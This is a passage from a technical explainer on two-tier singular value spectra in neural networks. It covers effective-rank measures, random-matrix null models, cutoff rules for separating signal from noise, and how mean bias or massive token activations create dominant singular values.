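# Two-tier singular value spectra in neural networks: what the leading group of singular values means and how to check it

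## What is a two-tier singular value spectrum?

An artificial neural network does most of its computing by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices. The matrices hold the network's weights, which training adjusts, and the lists passed between them are its activations. A weight matrix in a language model can have millions of entries, too many to inspect one by one, so researchers summarize it. One of the oldest ways to do this is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into simple pieces and ranks them by strength. These strengths are the matrix's singular values, and the list of them in descending order is its spectrum.

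Singular values often fall off gradually, but sometimes the spectrum has two parts. A few large values, perhaps ten times the size of the rest, are separated by a clear gap from a long tail of values of similar size. "Two-tier" is a descriptive name for this shape. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) used it for the output matrix of the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose first singular value is 135.43 and whose second is 22.88. Most papers call the large values outliers or spikes and the rest the bulk. Simple arithmetic is enough to show much of what is wrong with concluding from this shape that the few large values carry what the network has learned and the rest is noise.

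### Directions and strengths

A matrix A turns an input vector x into an output vector Ax. The SVD writes A as a sum of terms:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each term, vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is an output direction, and σᵢ is a non-negative scaling factor. The term multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The input directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. An input along vᵢ therefore produces an output along uᵢ that is σᵢ times as long, and no other term contributes.

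The number r of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix. Keeping only the first k terms gives a matrix of rank k, and by the Schmidt-Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank k is closer to A (described in Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022, *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*). In rough outline, the squares of all the entries of A add up to σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ², called the squared norm, because the directions are perpendicular. Dropping a term removes exactly σᵢ² from this total, so dropping the smallest terms removes the least. By the theorem, no other choice of directions does better. The closest matrix of rank k may still be a poor copy of A.

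A matrix has unique singular values, but its singular vectors are not completely unique. Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix mixes the vectors. In a leading group of five almost equal values, the five-dimensional space is well defined and kept stable by the wide gap below it, but the individual vectors are close to arbitrary. Anyone who wants to interpret "the third singular vector" of such a group should first check how far its singular value is from the neighbouring ones.

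### The same method on different matrices

A network offers several kinds of matrix to decompose, and a large singular value means something different in each.

For a single weight matrix, the input directions are the patterns that the layer amplifies most, and the output directions are the patterns it produces from them. The matrix Miyashita studied converts a language model's final internal state into a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. Each output direction is therefore a list of scores, one per token, and Miyashita characterised each direction by its highest-scoring tokens.

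Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text or an image. Each head has four weight matrices that act in pairs. The product of the value and output matrices determines what content moves. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed this product in CLIP, a model that links images and text. In each pair of singular vectors, one is the direction the head takes in from the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds), and the other is the direction it adds back. The singular value is the strength of the transfer. They caution that the effect on a real input also depends on the attention scores and on how well the input lines up with the input direction. Their left singular vectors are the input directions, the reverse of the formula above,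 because conventions vary between papers.

The product of a head's query and key matrices determines which positions the head attends to by giving each pair of positions a score. If x and y are the vectors at the two positions, the score is, up to scaling, the sum of the terms σᵢ(x·uᵢ)(vᵢ·y). Each singular value σᵢ therefore weights a match between one feature at the first position and another at the second. *SVD-Attention* (2026) accordingly treats the left singular vectors as a basis for queries and the right ones as a basis for keys. The number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed the head dimension, which is the small number of dimensions each head works in.

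An activation matrix stacks the vectors a network produces when run on data, with one row per token and one column per dimension. Its right singular vectors are directions in activation space, and its left singular vectors record how much of each direction every token has. If the average row is subtracted first (centring), the procedure is principal component analysis, and the squared singular values divided by the number of tokens are the variances along each direction. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, warns that using the same technique on weights and activations does not make the two analyses inherently connected. For example, *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) reports a flat spectrum for the query-key weights but a sharply concentrated one for the matrix that real text produces through them, so a gap in the activations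 is not evidence of a gap in the weights.

Finally, researchers decompose the history of training. They flatten each gradient, or each change between two saved checkpoints, into a vector with a coordinate for every parameter, and stack these vectors into a matrix. A large singular value means that many updates moved the parameters along a common line. In *Mode Dynamics* (2026), each such direction stays fixed for the whole run while its amplitude varies between checkpoints, and the directions depend on which checkpoints the experimenter saved. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) describes this as a different mathematical object from the SVD of a weight matrix, because it describes the course of the optimisation rather than what any layer does to its input.

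### How many values count?

A matrix with five singular values equal to 10 and five hundred equal to 1 has an exact rank of 505, because none of them is zero. On a plot, though, the gap between the two groups is clear, and most people would say that the matrix has rank 5, plus some noise.

Exact rank is not very useful for trained networks, because even slight noise makes every singular value non-zero. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an early survey of such spectra, found that the weight matrices of well-trained networks had full exact rank in nearly every case, although they did "shrink" by a softer measure of rank. Several such measures exist, usually called effective rank. They all give k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, but they give different values on a two-tier spectrum.

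| Summary | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Values above the gap | count | 5 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 10 |
| Participation ratio of squared values | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 19.8 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 446 |
| Share of squared norm in the leading five | (σ₁² + … + σ₅²) / Σσᵢ² | 50% |

The squares of the five large values sum to 500, as do the squares of the five hundred small ones, so the squared norm is 1,000. The stable rank divides this total by the largest square, 100, and gives 10, the number of values as large as the first that would produce the same squared norm. The participation ratio divides the square of the total by the sum of the values' fourth powers, 50,500, and gives about 20. The entropy effective rank, which *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced, uses the singular values rather than their squares.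 They sum to 550, of which the small values contribute 500. Dividing each value by this sum gives a probability distribution whose Shannon entropy (a measure of how evenly it is spread) is 6.10. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, about 446.

So the same matrix has an effective rank of 10, 20 or 446, mostly because the formulas give different weight to the large values. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that three common measures belong to one family, the Rényi entropies, whose members differ in a single parameter. The higher the parameter, the more the largest components dominate the result. Applied to the squared singular values of the example, the three measures give 100 (an entropy rank), 19.8 (the participation ratio) and 10 (the stable rank). This entropy rank is lower than Roy and Vetterli's 446 only because it squares the singular values before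 computing each one's fraction of the total.

Both versions are in use, sometimes in the same paper. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) computes the entropy rank of weights from their singular values, but computes the entropy rank of features from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to squared singular values. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio. A reported effective rank is hard to interpret, and impossible to compare with another, unless the paper gives the formula.

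The best measure depends on the purpose. The stable rank is good at detecting a dominant direction but describes the rest of the spectrum poorly. If one of the five large values in the example rises from 10 to 100, the stable rank drops from 10 to about 1.1, although the other 504 values have not changed. The entropy effective rank is still about 270. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers the entropy measure for this reason. In a language model trained with a penalty that concentrates its spectra, the entropy measure marked the point below which further truncation sharply damaged the model, while the stable rank did not. This evidence comes from one training method, which was designed to lower the entropy effective rank, so it may not carry over to ordinary networks. Still, computing both measures takes little computation, and a wide difference between them is a good sign of a few dominant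 values on top of a heavy tail. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses effective rank as a similar safeguard, to distinguish a cleanly low-dimensional spectrum from one large component plus a long tail.

Of the summaries in the table, the share of squared norm is the easiest to connect with approximation. Keeping only the five leading terms of the example removes half of the squared norm. For inputs with no preferred direction, it also removes half of the average squared length of the output. But the output doesn't change for an input along one of the leading directions, and the error for any input of length one is at most 1, compared with a largest possible output of 10. Whether five terms are enough therefore depends on which inputs the matrix receives, which can't be determined from its singular values.

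A tenfold gap does not by itself make a matrix approximately low-rank, because many small values can together hold more of the squared norm than a few large ones. With 55 small values instead of five hundred, the leading five would hold 90% of the squared norm, and it would be fair to call the matrix approximately low-rank. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values, a common width for a language model, the same five values would hold 11% if the rest were all as small as before.

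The tail can raise the entropy effective rank without being important. Del Giudice stresses that effective dimensionality describes the whole spectrum and does not try to separate signal from noise. Five hundred directions of pure noise would raise the entropy effective rank as much as five hundred useful ones.

### Axes and cutoffs

How clear a gap looks also depends on the plot. On a linear axis, the tail of the example forms a shelf one tenth as high as the leading group. Many plots show squared singular values instead, since these correspond to variance. The shelf is then one hundredth as high and hard to tell from zero, although it still holds half of the squared norm. On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios span equal distances, so the gap is always one power of ten wide. Squaring the values doubles every distance on this axis but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

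A linear axis can also suggest a gap where none exists. For example, singular values that follow the smooth rule σᵢ = 10/i (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 and so on) drop steeply and then run almost flat on a linear plot, so a hurried reader will see two tiers. With both axes logarithmic, the same values lie on a straight line.

A logarithmic axis can also show a misleading drop. The value-output product of a head with dimension 64 has at most 64 non-zero singular values, however many rows it has. Rounding errors make the remaining computed values tiny instead of exactly zero, and a logarithmic axis that includes them has to span many powers of ten. The first 64 values then look almost equal, followed by a sharp drop that reflects only the head dimension. Ending the plot at the largest possible rank, here 64, avoids this.

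Miyashita's plots can be interpreted in more than one way. For a second model, Gemma-2-2B, the caption describes the decay of the top twenty singular values as a power law, while the text says that on a logarithmic scale they form steps and do not follow a power law. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sharp drop after the first value is beyond doubt, but only the first twenty of 1,536 values are published. The twentieth is 14.31. The first value could therefore hold anywhere from about 5% of the squared norm, if the unpublished values all stay near that level, to about 80%, if they fall to zero at once.

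To avoid judging by eye, researchers often count the values above a fixed cutoff, such as 10% of the largest. One experiment on gradients from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, used this rule. But a cutoff gives a count even when the spectrum is smooth. For the curve 10/i, a cutoff at 10% of the largest value gives ten components, one at 5% gives twenty, and one at 20% gives five. Each count is just 1 divided by the cutoff, so it gives no information about the matrix. In the two-tier example, every cutoff between 11% and 99% gives five components, but a cutoff at 9% gives 505, because the edge of the tail is exactly at the popular 10% cutoff.

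Counts based on a share of the squared norm also depend heavily on the cutoff. In the example, five values are enough to reach 50%, but 51% takes fifteen and 90% takes 405. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses a measure of this type, notes that any choice of threshold is arbitrary, and also reports the stable rank and the entropy effective rank. A simple precaution is to vary the cutoff over a wide range and check whether the count stays the same. If it does, the gap is a real feature of the matrix, but it may still be one that could arise by chance. The usual basis for checking this is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the spectrum of a large matrix of independent random entries.

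## Could the gap come from chance or from how the matrix was built?

Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, even a matrix of pure noise has singular values of many sizes. Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, with n no larger than m, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/m. Write c for the ratio n/m. As the matrix grows, its singular values fill the interval from a = 1 − √c to b = 1 + √c with the density

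f(x) = √((x² − a²)(b² − x²)) / (πcx)

and none remain outside it. For a square matrix, c is 1 and the interval runs from 0 to 2. Half of the values then lie below 0.81, so the largest is only about two and a half times the median. If the entries have standard deviation s instead, the upper edge is s(√n + √m). A square matrix of width 4,096 whose entries have standard deviation 0.02 therefore has its edge at 2.56.

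In a finite noise matrix, the largest singular value can land slightly past the edge. For a 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix with its edge at 2, the largest value exceeds 2.003 about one time in ten. Noise of this kind doesn't produce a few values ten times larger than the rest.

### A signal inside the noise

In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) worked out the effect of adding a few non-random terms to a noise matrix. In the simplest case, the added term is tuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors unrelated to the noise and t is the strength of the signal. For a square matrix with edge 2, if t is at most 1, the largest singular value stays at the edge, and in the limit of large matrices its singular vectors have no overlap with u and v. If t is greater than 1, one singular value leaves the bulk and approaches t + 1/t. The squared overlap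 of its left singular vector with u, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between them, approaches 1 − 1/t², as does that of its right singular vector with v.

The outlier is larger than the signal because noise adds to the output. If the input is v, the output is tu plus a noise vector of length about 1 that is nearly perpendicular to u, so the output's length is about √(t² + 1). An input tilted slightly away from v gives a longer output, with a maximum length of t + 1/t.

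A signal of strength 1.2 gives an outlier at 2.03, barely above the edge, and a squared overlap of 0.31, so the singular vector points about 56 degrees away from the true direction. At strength 20, the outlier is at 20.05, about ten times the edge, and the squared overlap is 0.998, so the vector is only about 3 degrees off. A value just outside the bulk can therefore be real even though its vector is mostly noise.

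In a rectangular matrix the threshold falls to the fourth root of c. The query matrix of one attention head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 64 rows and 768 columns. If it were pure noise, scaled as above, its singular values would lie between 0.71 and 1.29, and a signal would need a strength of only 0.54 to stand out. But the two singular vectors are no longer equally reliable. For a signal of strength 1, the formulas give a squared overlap of 0.85 for the 64-entry vector and 0.46 for the 768-entry vector.

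These results are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they hold well at modest sizes. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) added signals of strength 3 and 2 to 100 by 200 noise matrices. Over 100 draws, the squared overlaps averaged 0.940 and 0.859, compared with predictions of 0.939 and 0.860.

The threshold depends on the type of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also treat a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. That case has no threshold, so any signal pushes one value above 1 and another below it. A signal of strength 0.1 gives values of about 1.05 and 0.95.

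A tenfold gap is therefore strong evidence against independent, identically distributed noise. It is much weaker evidence of learning, because the theorem applies to any added low-rank term, whatever its source. A non-zero average would produce such a gap, and so would several features of how people build these matrices.

### Gaps that come from construction

The clearest example of a gap that comes from how the matrix was built is the rank limit set by the head dimension. In GPT-2 the head dimension is 64, so a head's 768 by 768 query-key product has at most 64 non-zero singular values, and the spectrum drops to zero after them even before training starts.

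Activation matrices have a similar limit when there are too few samples. Fifty tokens from a model of width 768 give at most 50 non-zero singular values, or 49 after centring. A larger sample removes this limit, but sampling error still spreads out the singular values. Suppose the activations vary by the same amount in all 768 directions. With 3,072 tokens, the ratio c of width to tokens is 1/4, and the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5 times their true common size, a ninefold range in variance. With 76,800 tokens, they run from 0.9 to 1.1. This error produces a slope in the spectrum, which a reader may mistake for a ranking of directions, but it doesn't produce a separate leading group.

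Unequal row scales can produce a gap even when all the entries are independent. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix has rows of length close to 1 and a largest singular value of about 2. If five rows are multiplied by 20, they contribute five singular values between about 18 and 22, because random rows of this length are nearly perpendicular. The other 995 values stay below about 2. Unequal column scales have the same effect, and they occur in practice. Many transformers multiply each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned gain just before the query and key matrices. An analyst can fold these gains into the weights or leave them out, and this choice changes the spectrum.

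Multiplying random matrices together also changes the bulk. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a work-in-progress analysis from 2026, simulated the query-key product of a random head with GPT-2's dimensions. The squared singular values spread further than the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for a single matrix, with a heavier upper tail, so using the single-matrix edge as a cutoff would count a few of these random values as signal. But the effect is modest, because the product's largest singular value cannot exceed the product of the factors' largest values, and its smallest non-zero one cannot fall below the product of their smallest. Since each factor's values run from 0.71 to 1.29, the 64 non-zero values of a random GPT-2 head can differ by a factor of at most about 3.3.

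Most heads in the trained GPT-2 look similar to this baseline. The largest squared singular value is typically about 4 times the smallest non-zero one, which is a factor of 2 in the singular values themselves. Head 6 in layer 7 follows the random curve closely, while head 0 in layer 1 has values well above it, and the largest values generally occur in the earliest layers. The analysis goes too far in treating any departure from the baseline as learned structure. Its null model is a product of two matrices with independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, so unequal row or column scales would also cause a departure.

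### Rescaling the query and key matrices

A head's attention scores depend on its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product QᵀK. Multiplying one row of Q by 20 and dividing the same row of K by 20 leaves this product unchanged, so the head behaves exactly as before. But the matrices' individual singular values change. If Q and K both started as noise with singular values between 0.71 and 1.29, Q now has one near 20 and K has one near 0.05.

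More generally, for any invertible 64 by 64 matrix M, replacing Q with MQ and K with (M⁻¹)ᵀK leaves the product unchanged:

(MQ)ᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀK = QᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀK = QᵀK

A suitable M can make all 64 singular values of Q equal, or give Q a leading group of any size. The head's function therefore doesn't determine the spectrum of either matrix, and we can't infer what the head computes from a gap in Q alone. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Some designs restrict the choice of M. Bias terms have to be rescaled along with the rows, models that rotate queries and keys to encode position allow only those M that commute with the rotations, and models that normalise queries and keys allow even fewer.

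A penalty on large weights makes training favour factors of similar size, so a gap in Q may reflect how training went. For claims about function, though, the product is the matrix to decompose.

### A gap or a power law?

A smoothly decaying spectrum, such as 10/i, can look like two tiers on a linear plot. The ratio of each singular value to the next is a better guide. If the values fall as i^(−α), the first ratio is 2^α, the second is 1.5^α, and the ratios keep shrinking towards 1. In the example with five values of 10 and five hundred of 1, every ratio is 1 except the fifth, which is 10.

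A power law begins with a tenfold drop only if α is about 3.3, and its next two drops would then be by factors of 3.8 and 2.6. A few singular values are enough to rule out a power law for the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first value is 5.9 times the second, and a power law with that first step would have a twentieth value of about 0.06, but the published value is 14.31.

Activations may often lack such a gap. In *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, Liu, Paquette and Sous report that hidden activations in transformers consistently follow power laws with exponents below 1, which rise gradually across layers and with fine-tuning. If the i-th value is proportional to i^(−α) with α below 1, the first value is less than twice the second. At α = 0.5, the hundredth value is a tenth of the first.

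Fitting a straight line to a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law, because many curves look straight over a short range. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* describes the spectra of large modern networks as having power-law tails. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested this on image classifiers with the Hill estimator, which measures the local slope along the tail. A true power law gives a long flat stretch when this slope is plotted, and they found none in most of the networks. They also ran significance tests on eight layers and compared the power law with a version that has an exponential cutoff. Six of the eight layers failed. The tails were still heavy, so ruling out a power law did not establish a gap.

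Heavy tails also affect which null model is appropriate. The Marchenko-Pastur law requires entries with finite variance, and its sharp edge requires a somewhat stronger condition. If the weights are heavy-tailed, a single huge entry can create a large singular value in a matrix with no other structure.

### Near-equal leading values

When several signals have the same strength, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi can predict only how close the observed singular vectors are to the space spanned by the true ones.

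Noise mixes the singular vectors of two signals if their strengths are too close, and how close depends on the size of the matrix. In a 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix with edge 2, the noise couples any two fixed directions with a strength of about 0.03. Signals of strength 20 and 21 differ by much more than that, so noise rotates their vectors into each other by only about one degree. Signals of strength 20 and 20.02 differ by less than the coupling, so their vectors mix heavily.

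To check whether the leading singular vectors are stable, one can add a small amount of random noise to a weight matrix, or redraw the tokens behind an activation matrix, and repeat the decomposition. If the individual vectors move a lot while the space they span barely changes, a claim about "the second direction" is poorly supported, but a claim about the whole space may still hold. For the same reason, comparisons between two training runs should use the angles between the spaces.

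### Where to put the cutoff

Using the Marchenko-Pastur edge on a trained matrix requires an estimate of the noise level. The variance of the entries is too high an estimate because it includes the signal. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways around this problem. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) discards the top and bottom 20% of the singular values, matches the middle 60% to the quantiles of the Marchenko-Pastur law, and adds a small allowance for the largest noise singular value in a finite matrix. Gaussian broadening smooths the singular values into a curve and finds the Marchenko-Pastur density closest to it.

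In 2014, Gavish and Donoho proposed a different cutoff, chosen to reconstruct the signal with the least squared error. For square matrices, it is 4/√3, or about 2.31, when the noise edge is 2. This number follows from the spike formulas. Dropping a component of true strength t gives a squared error of t². Keeping it at its observed strength y = t + 1/t gives an error of y² + t² − 2yt(1 − 1/t²), because the observed vectors differ from the true ones. Keeping is better only if y is less than 2t(1 − 1/t²), which simplifies to t² > 3. At t = √3, the observed value is exactly 4/√3. Signals with strengths between 1 and 1.73 can therefore be detectable even though keeping them at their observed strength increases the error.

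A control that needs no formula is to shuffle all the entries of the matrix at random many times and recompute the spectrum each time. Shuffling preserves the exact distribution of the weights, including any heavy tail, but not their arrangement. The resulting edge is slightly too high because the shuffled entries still include the signal's contribution to the variance. The table compares the rules for a 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix. For the shuffle, the matrix also contains one signal of strength 20 spread over many entries.

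| Rule | Cutoff | Weakest signal that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Marchenko-Pastur edge | 2.000 | 1.00 |
| Edge with finite-size allowance | 2.003 | 1.05 |
| Gavish-Donoho | 2.309 | 1.73 |
| Largest value after shuffling | about 2.37 | about 1.8 |

Nishikawa and colleagues object that the Gavish-Donoho rule can mistake random components for signal in matrices of finite size. That objection applies better to a cutoff at the edge itself, since Gavish and Donoho's cutoff is stricter for a square matrix with known noise. All four rules give the same result for a value of 20 and differ for values close to the edge, so for a tenfold gap the choice of null model matters far more than the choice of rule.

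That choice includes how to shuffle. In the matrix with five enlarged rows, a full shuffle scatters the large entries and leaves no singular value near 20, which wrongly suggests that the original arrangement held some pattern. Shuffling within each row keeps the row lengths, and the five large values remain. If a gap survives this shuffle, the row scales are enough to explain it. For a head's product matrix, one should shuffle the two factors separately and then multiply them, because shuffling the product itself would remove the rank limit of 64 and give a matrix that the head could not produce.

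One can also test the singular vectors instead of the singular values. In a random matrix, the entries of each singular vector look like draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, where m is the number of entries in the vector. This is known as the Porter-Thomas distribution. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) compared each vector with this prediction, correcting for the fact that singular vectors always have length 1. In the first hidden layer of a small image classifier, the vectors departed from the random pattern for singular values above 2.3, which were about 14% of the singular values. A Marchenko-Pastur fit to the same layer put the upper edge of the random bulk near 2, so the two methods roughly agreed.

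The vector test can miss learned directions and flag unlearned ones. A learned direction spread evenly over many coordinates can look Gaussian and pass as random. In the matrix with five enlarged rows, nothing was learned, but the leading output vectors fail the test because they are concentrated on five coordinates. The input vectors pass, which is a good reason to test both input and output vectors. Staats and colleagues also averaged their results over 15 neighbouring vectors, which would mix a leading group of only five with ten vectors from the tail.

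In Nishikawa and colleagues' tests on small networks, the choice of fitting method made little practical difference. They trained a three-layer network, LeNet and AlexNet on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the three-layer network's second layer on MNIST, BEMA gave 20 signal values out of 512 and Gaussian broadening gave 17. In its first layer on CIFAR-10, the counts were 226 and 260 out of 1,024. Truncating every layer of LeNet gave 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either method. The researchers also proposed a score for cutoffs, based on the predicted overlap between observed and true vectors. Its average correlation with test accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93. Both the score and the accuracy change with the number of values kept, so the correlation is only modest support for using the score to find the right cutoff.

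The Marchenko-Pastur edge marks where noise should end, but a spectrum can run smoothly across it with no gap. In the CIFAR-10 counts, more than two hundred values lie above the edge, which is too many to be a small leading group.

Some of the values below the edge also mattered for accuracy. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed the values inside the Marchenko-Pastur range from an MNIST network, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, which more than triples the error rate. They had studied only networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent for which earlier tests had rejected heavy tails, and these conditions favour the noise model.

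### What these tests found in trained networks

In 2022, Thamm and colleagues reported results for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for the pretrained AlexNet and VGG models, which were already old. Besides fitting the bulk, they measured the spacing between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix these values repel each other, so very small spacings are rare, whereas unrelated values would often clump. The spacing pattern doesn't depend on the exact shape of the bulk, so this test needs no fitted edge. No layer they tested departed significantly from the random prediction, even after full training. Most singular vectors also looked random, and the clearest exceptions belonged to the largest singular values. Thamm and colleagues concluded that learned information may be concentrated there.

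They also showed where this reasoning fails. If a network learns to copy another network whose weights are random, its own weights will look random too, however well it has learned. The reasoning also failed for "lazy" training, in which they rescaled the output so that the weights barely moved. The layer they examined kept its Marchenko-Pastur spectrum and all its singular vectors passed as random, yet the network reached 50.4% test accuracy, against 55.2% for ordinary training. Resetting that layer to its initial weights lowered the accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that was not visible in its spectrum. Subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones revealed it, because the difference had non-random singular vectors at its largest singular values. When the initial weights are available, this subtraction is a more sensitive test than any cutoff on the trained matrix.

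Staats and colleagues set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured the accuracy. In one convolutional layer, training accuracy did not drop until they had removed about 90% of the values. When they trained the same network on random labels, which it could only memorise, accuracy dropped sharply after they had removed about 30%. The memorised labels depended on intermediate values whose vectors had passed the randomness test, so the network may still use a vector that looks random.

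They also shifted the large singular values down to correct for inflation by noise. Doing this and removing the small values raised test accuracy by up to 6% in networks trained with some wrong labels, but not in networks that had overfitted severely. Their printed formula for the shift is missing a factor of 1/√2 that Nishikawa and colleagues include. Without this factor, an observed value of 20.05 would become 28.3 instead of 20.

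In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), the same Leipzig researchers examined three pretrained transformer language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. They found that some types of weight matrix departed strongly from the Marchenko-Pastur law while others stayed close to their initial state, a pattern that was consistent across blocks and models. The departures appeared among both the largest and the smallest singular values. They also found that the singular vectors at both ends overlapped considerably with the main directions of the activation covariance, the matrix that records how strongly activations vary along each direction. Searching for learned structure only above the gap would therefore miss the structure among the smallest singular values in these models.

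## Is the leading group only an average, or a few extreme tokens or coordinates?

A dominant singular value in an activation matrix often has a simple cause, such as the average vector, a single token with a huge vector, or a single coordinate with huge values. We can compare the three using a matrix of 10,000 tokens by 1,000 dimensions whose entries are independent noise with standard deviation 1. Its noise edge is √10,000 + √1,000, or about 132, so a tenfold gap requires a singular value of about 1,316.

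### The average vector

Suppose every row of the matrix is the same mean vector μ plus noise. The matrix is then

X = 1μᵀ + Z

where 1 is a column of N ones, one per token, and Z is the noise. The first term has rank one. A column of N ones has length √N, so the term's singular value is √N‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. Its right singular vector points along μ, and its left singular vector has the same entry, 1/√N, for every token.

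If the mean is m standard deviations in each of d coordinates, its length is m√d. Dividing the singular value by the noise edge, √N + √d, gives

m / (1/√N + 1/√d)

For 10,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, this ratio reaches 10 when m is 0.42. This shift is hard to see in a single coordinate, where it makes about 66% of the values positive instead of 50%. It produces a large singular value because it lies entirely in one direction, while the noise is spread over a thousand. The mean accounts for only about 15% of the squared norm. Larger matrices reach the same ratio with a smaller shift, 0.17 standard deviations for a million tokens and 4,096 dimensions.

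Centring removes the rank-one term, and the largest singular value falls back to about 132. If a gap disappears after centring, it came from the mean.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, found a strong mean of this kind in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that they trained on 100 billion tokens. Late in training, one singular value dominated in the inputs to the last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Its right singular vector pointed in almost the same direction as the mean, with a cosine similarity close to 0.99.

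They also tracked the ratio of the mean vector's length to the root-mean-square length of the token vectors. The square of this ratio is the mean's share of the squared norm. In the noise example, with m at 0.42, the ratio is 0.39. In the trained model it generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. At an early checkpoint, both the attention and feed-forward blocks increased it, while at a late one the increase came mainly from the feed-forward blocks.

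Late in training, the mean also accounted for most of the size of the largest individual activations in deep layers. For each of the top 0.1% of entries by absolute value, Cao and colleagues divided the squared mean of the entry's coordinate by the squared entry. This ratio was negligible early in training, but its median in these layers later reached about 95%. Since the square root of 0.95 is about 0.97, the mean typically supplied about 97% of the size of such an entry.

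A shifted mean has this effect because the tails of a Gaussian distribution are thin. If a coordinate has a mean of three standard deviations, about 2.3% of its values exceed five standard deviations. With a mean of zero, the fraction would be about 40,000 times smaller. After the researchers subtracted the mean, the remaining values were much closer to Gaussian.

They wanted to train models with 4-bit numbers. In this format, a block of entries shares one scale, so a single huge entry leaves little precision for the others. Their method stores the mean separately. For Qwen3-0.6B, plain 4-bit training ended with a loss 2.70% above that of 16-bit training, and separating the mean cut this gap to 1.19%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank only from 1.03% to 0.81%. The mean was also much weaker in gradients, where subtracting it reduced the rounding error only from 13.6% to 13.5%.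 A leading group in a gradient matrix may therefore need another explanation.

A high cosine between the mean and the top singular vector is not enough to show that the mean caused the gap. Cao and colleagues write the mean in terms of the SVD:

μ = (σ₁β₁v₁ + σ₂β₂v₂ + …) / √N

Here βₖ is the cosine between the k-th left singular vector and a vector with equal entries for all tokens. If σ₁ is large enough, the mean points along v₁ even when β₁ is tiny. For example, suppose one token in the noise matrix has a vector 1,000 times as long as the others. Its contribution to the mean has length 3.2, ten times the length of the other tokens' average vector, so the cosine between the mean and v₁ is 0.995. But centring barely changes σ₁, because it subtracts only one ten-thousandth of the long vector from its own row.

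Cao and colleagues found that almost every token's vector had a positive cosine with the mean direction, while the cosines with the second singular vector had mixed signs. This is better evidence than a single cosine, because one token with a huge vector would not produce this pattern.

Centring can remove learned structure as well. In a sample of French text, every vector may contain a component that marks the language, and centring would remove it along with the rest of the mean. If the sample also contained English, the component would vary between tokens and remain after centring. In image classifiers, the mean over all images similarly creates an outlier, separate from those that distinguish the classes. It therefore makes sense to report the spectrum both before and after centring, along with the mean's share of the squared norm.

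### Tokens with huge vectors

In many language models, a few tokens have activations thousands of times larger than normal. Sun and colleagues described these "massive activations" in 2024. They usually occur in a few coordinates, at the marker that begins a text or at delimiters such as punctuation, and they hardly depend on the rest of the text.

The same tokens often become attention sinks, which receive most of the attention from many heads despite carrying little meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when there is no useful information to move. The beginning marker's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

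Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a huge token vector forces a dominant singular value. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

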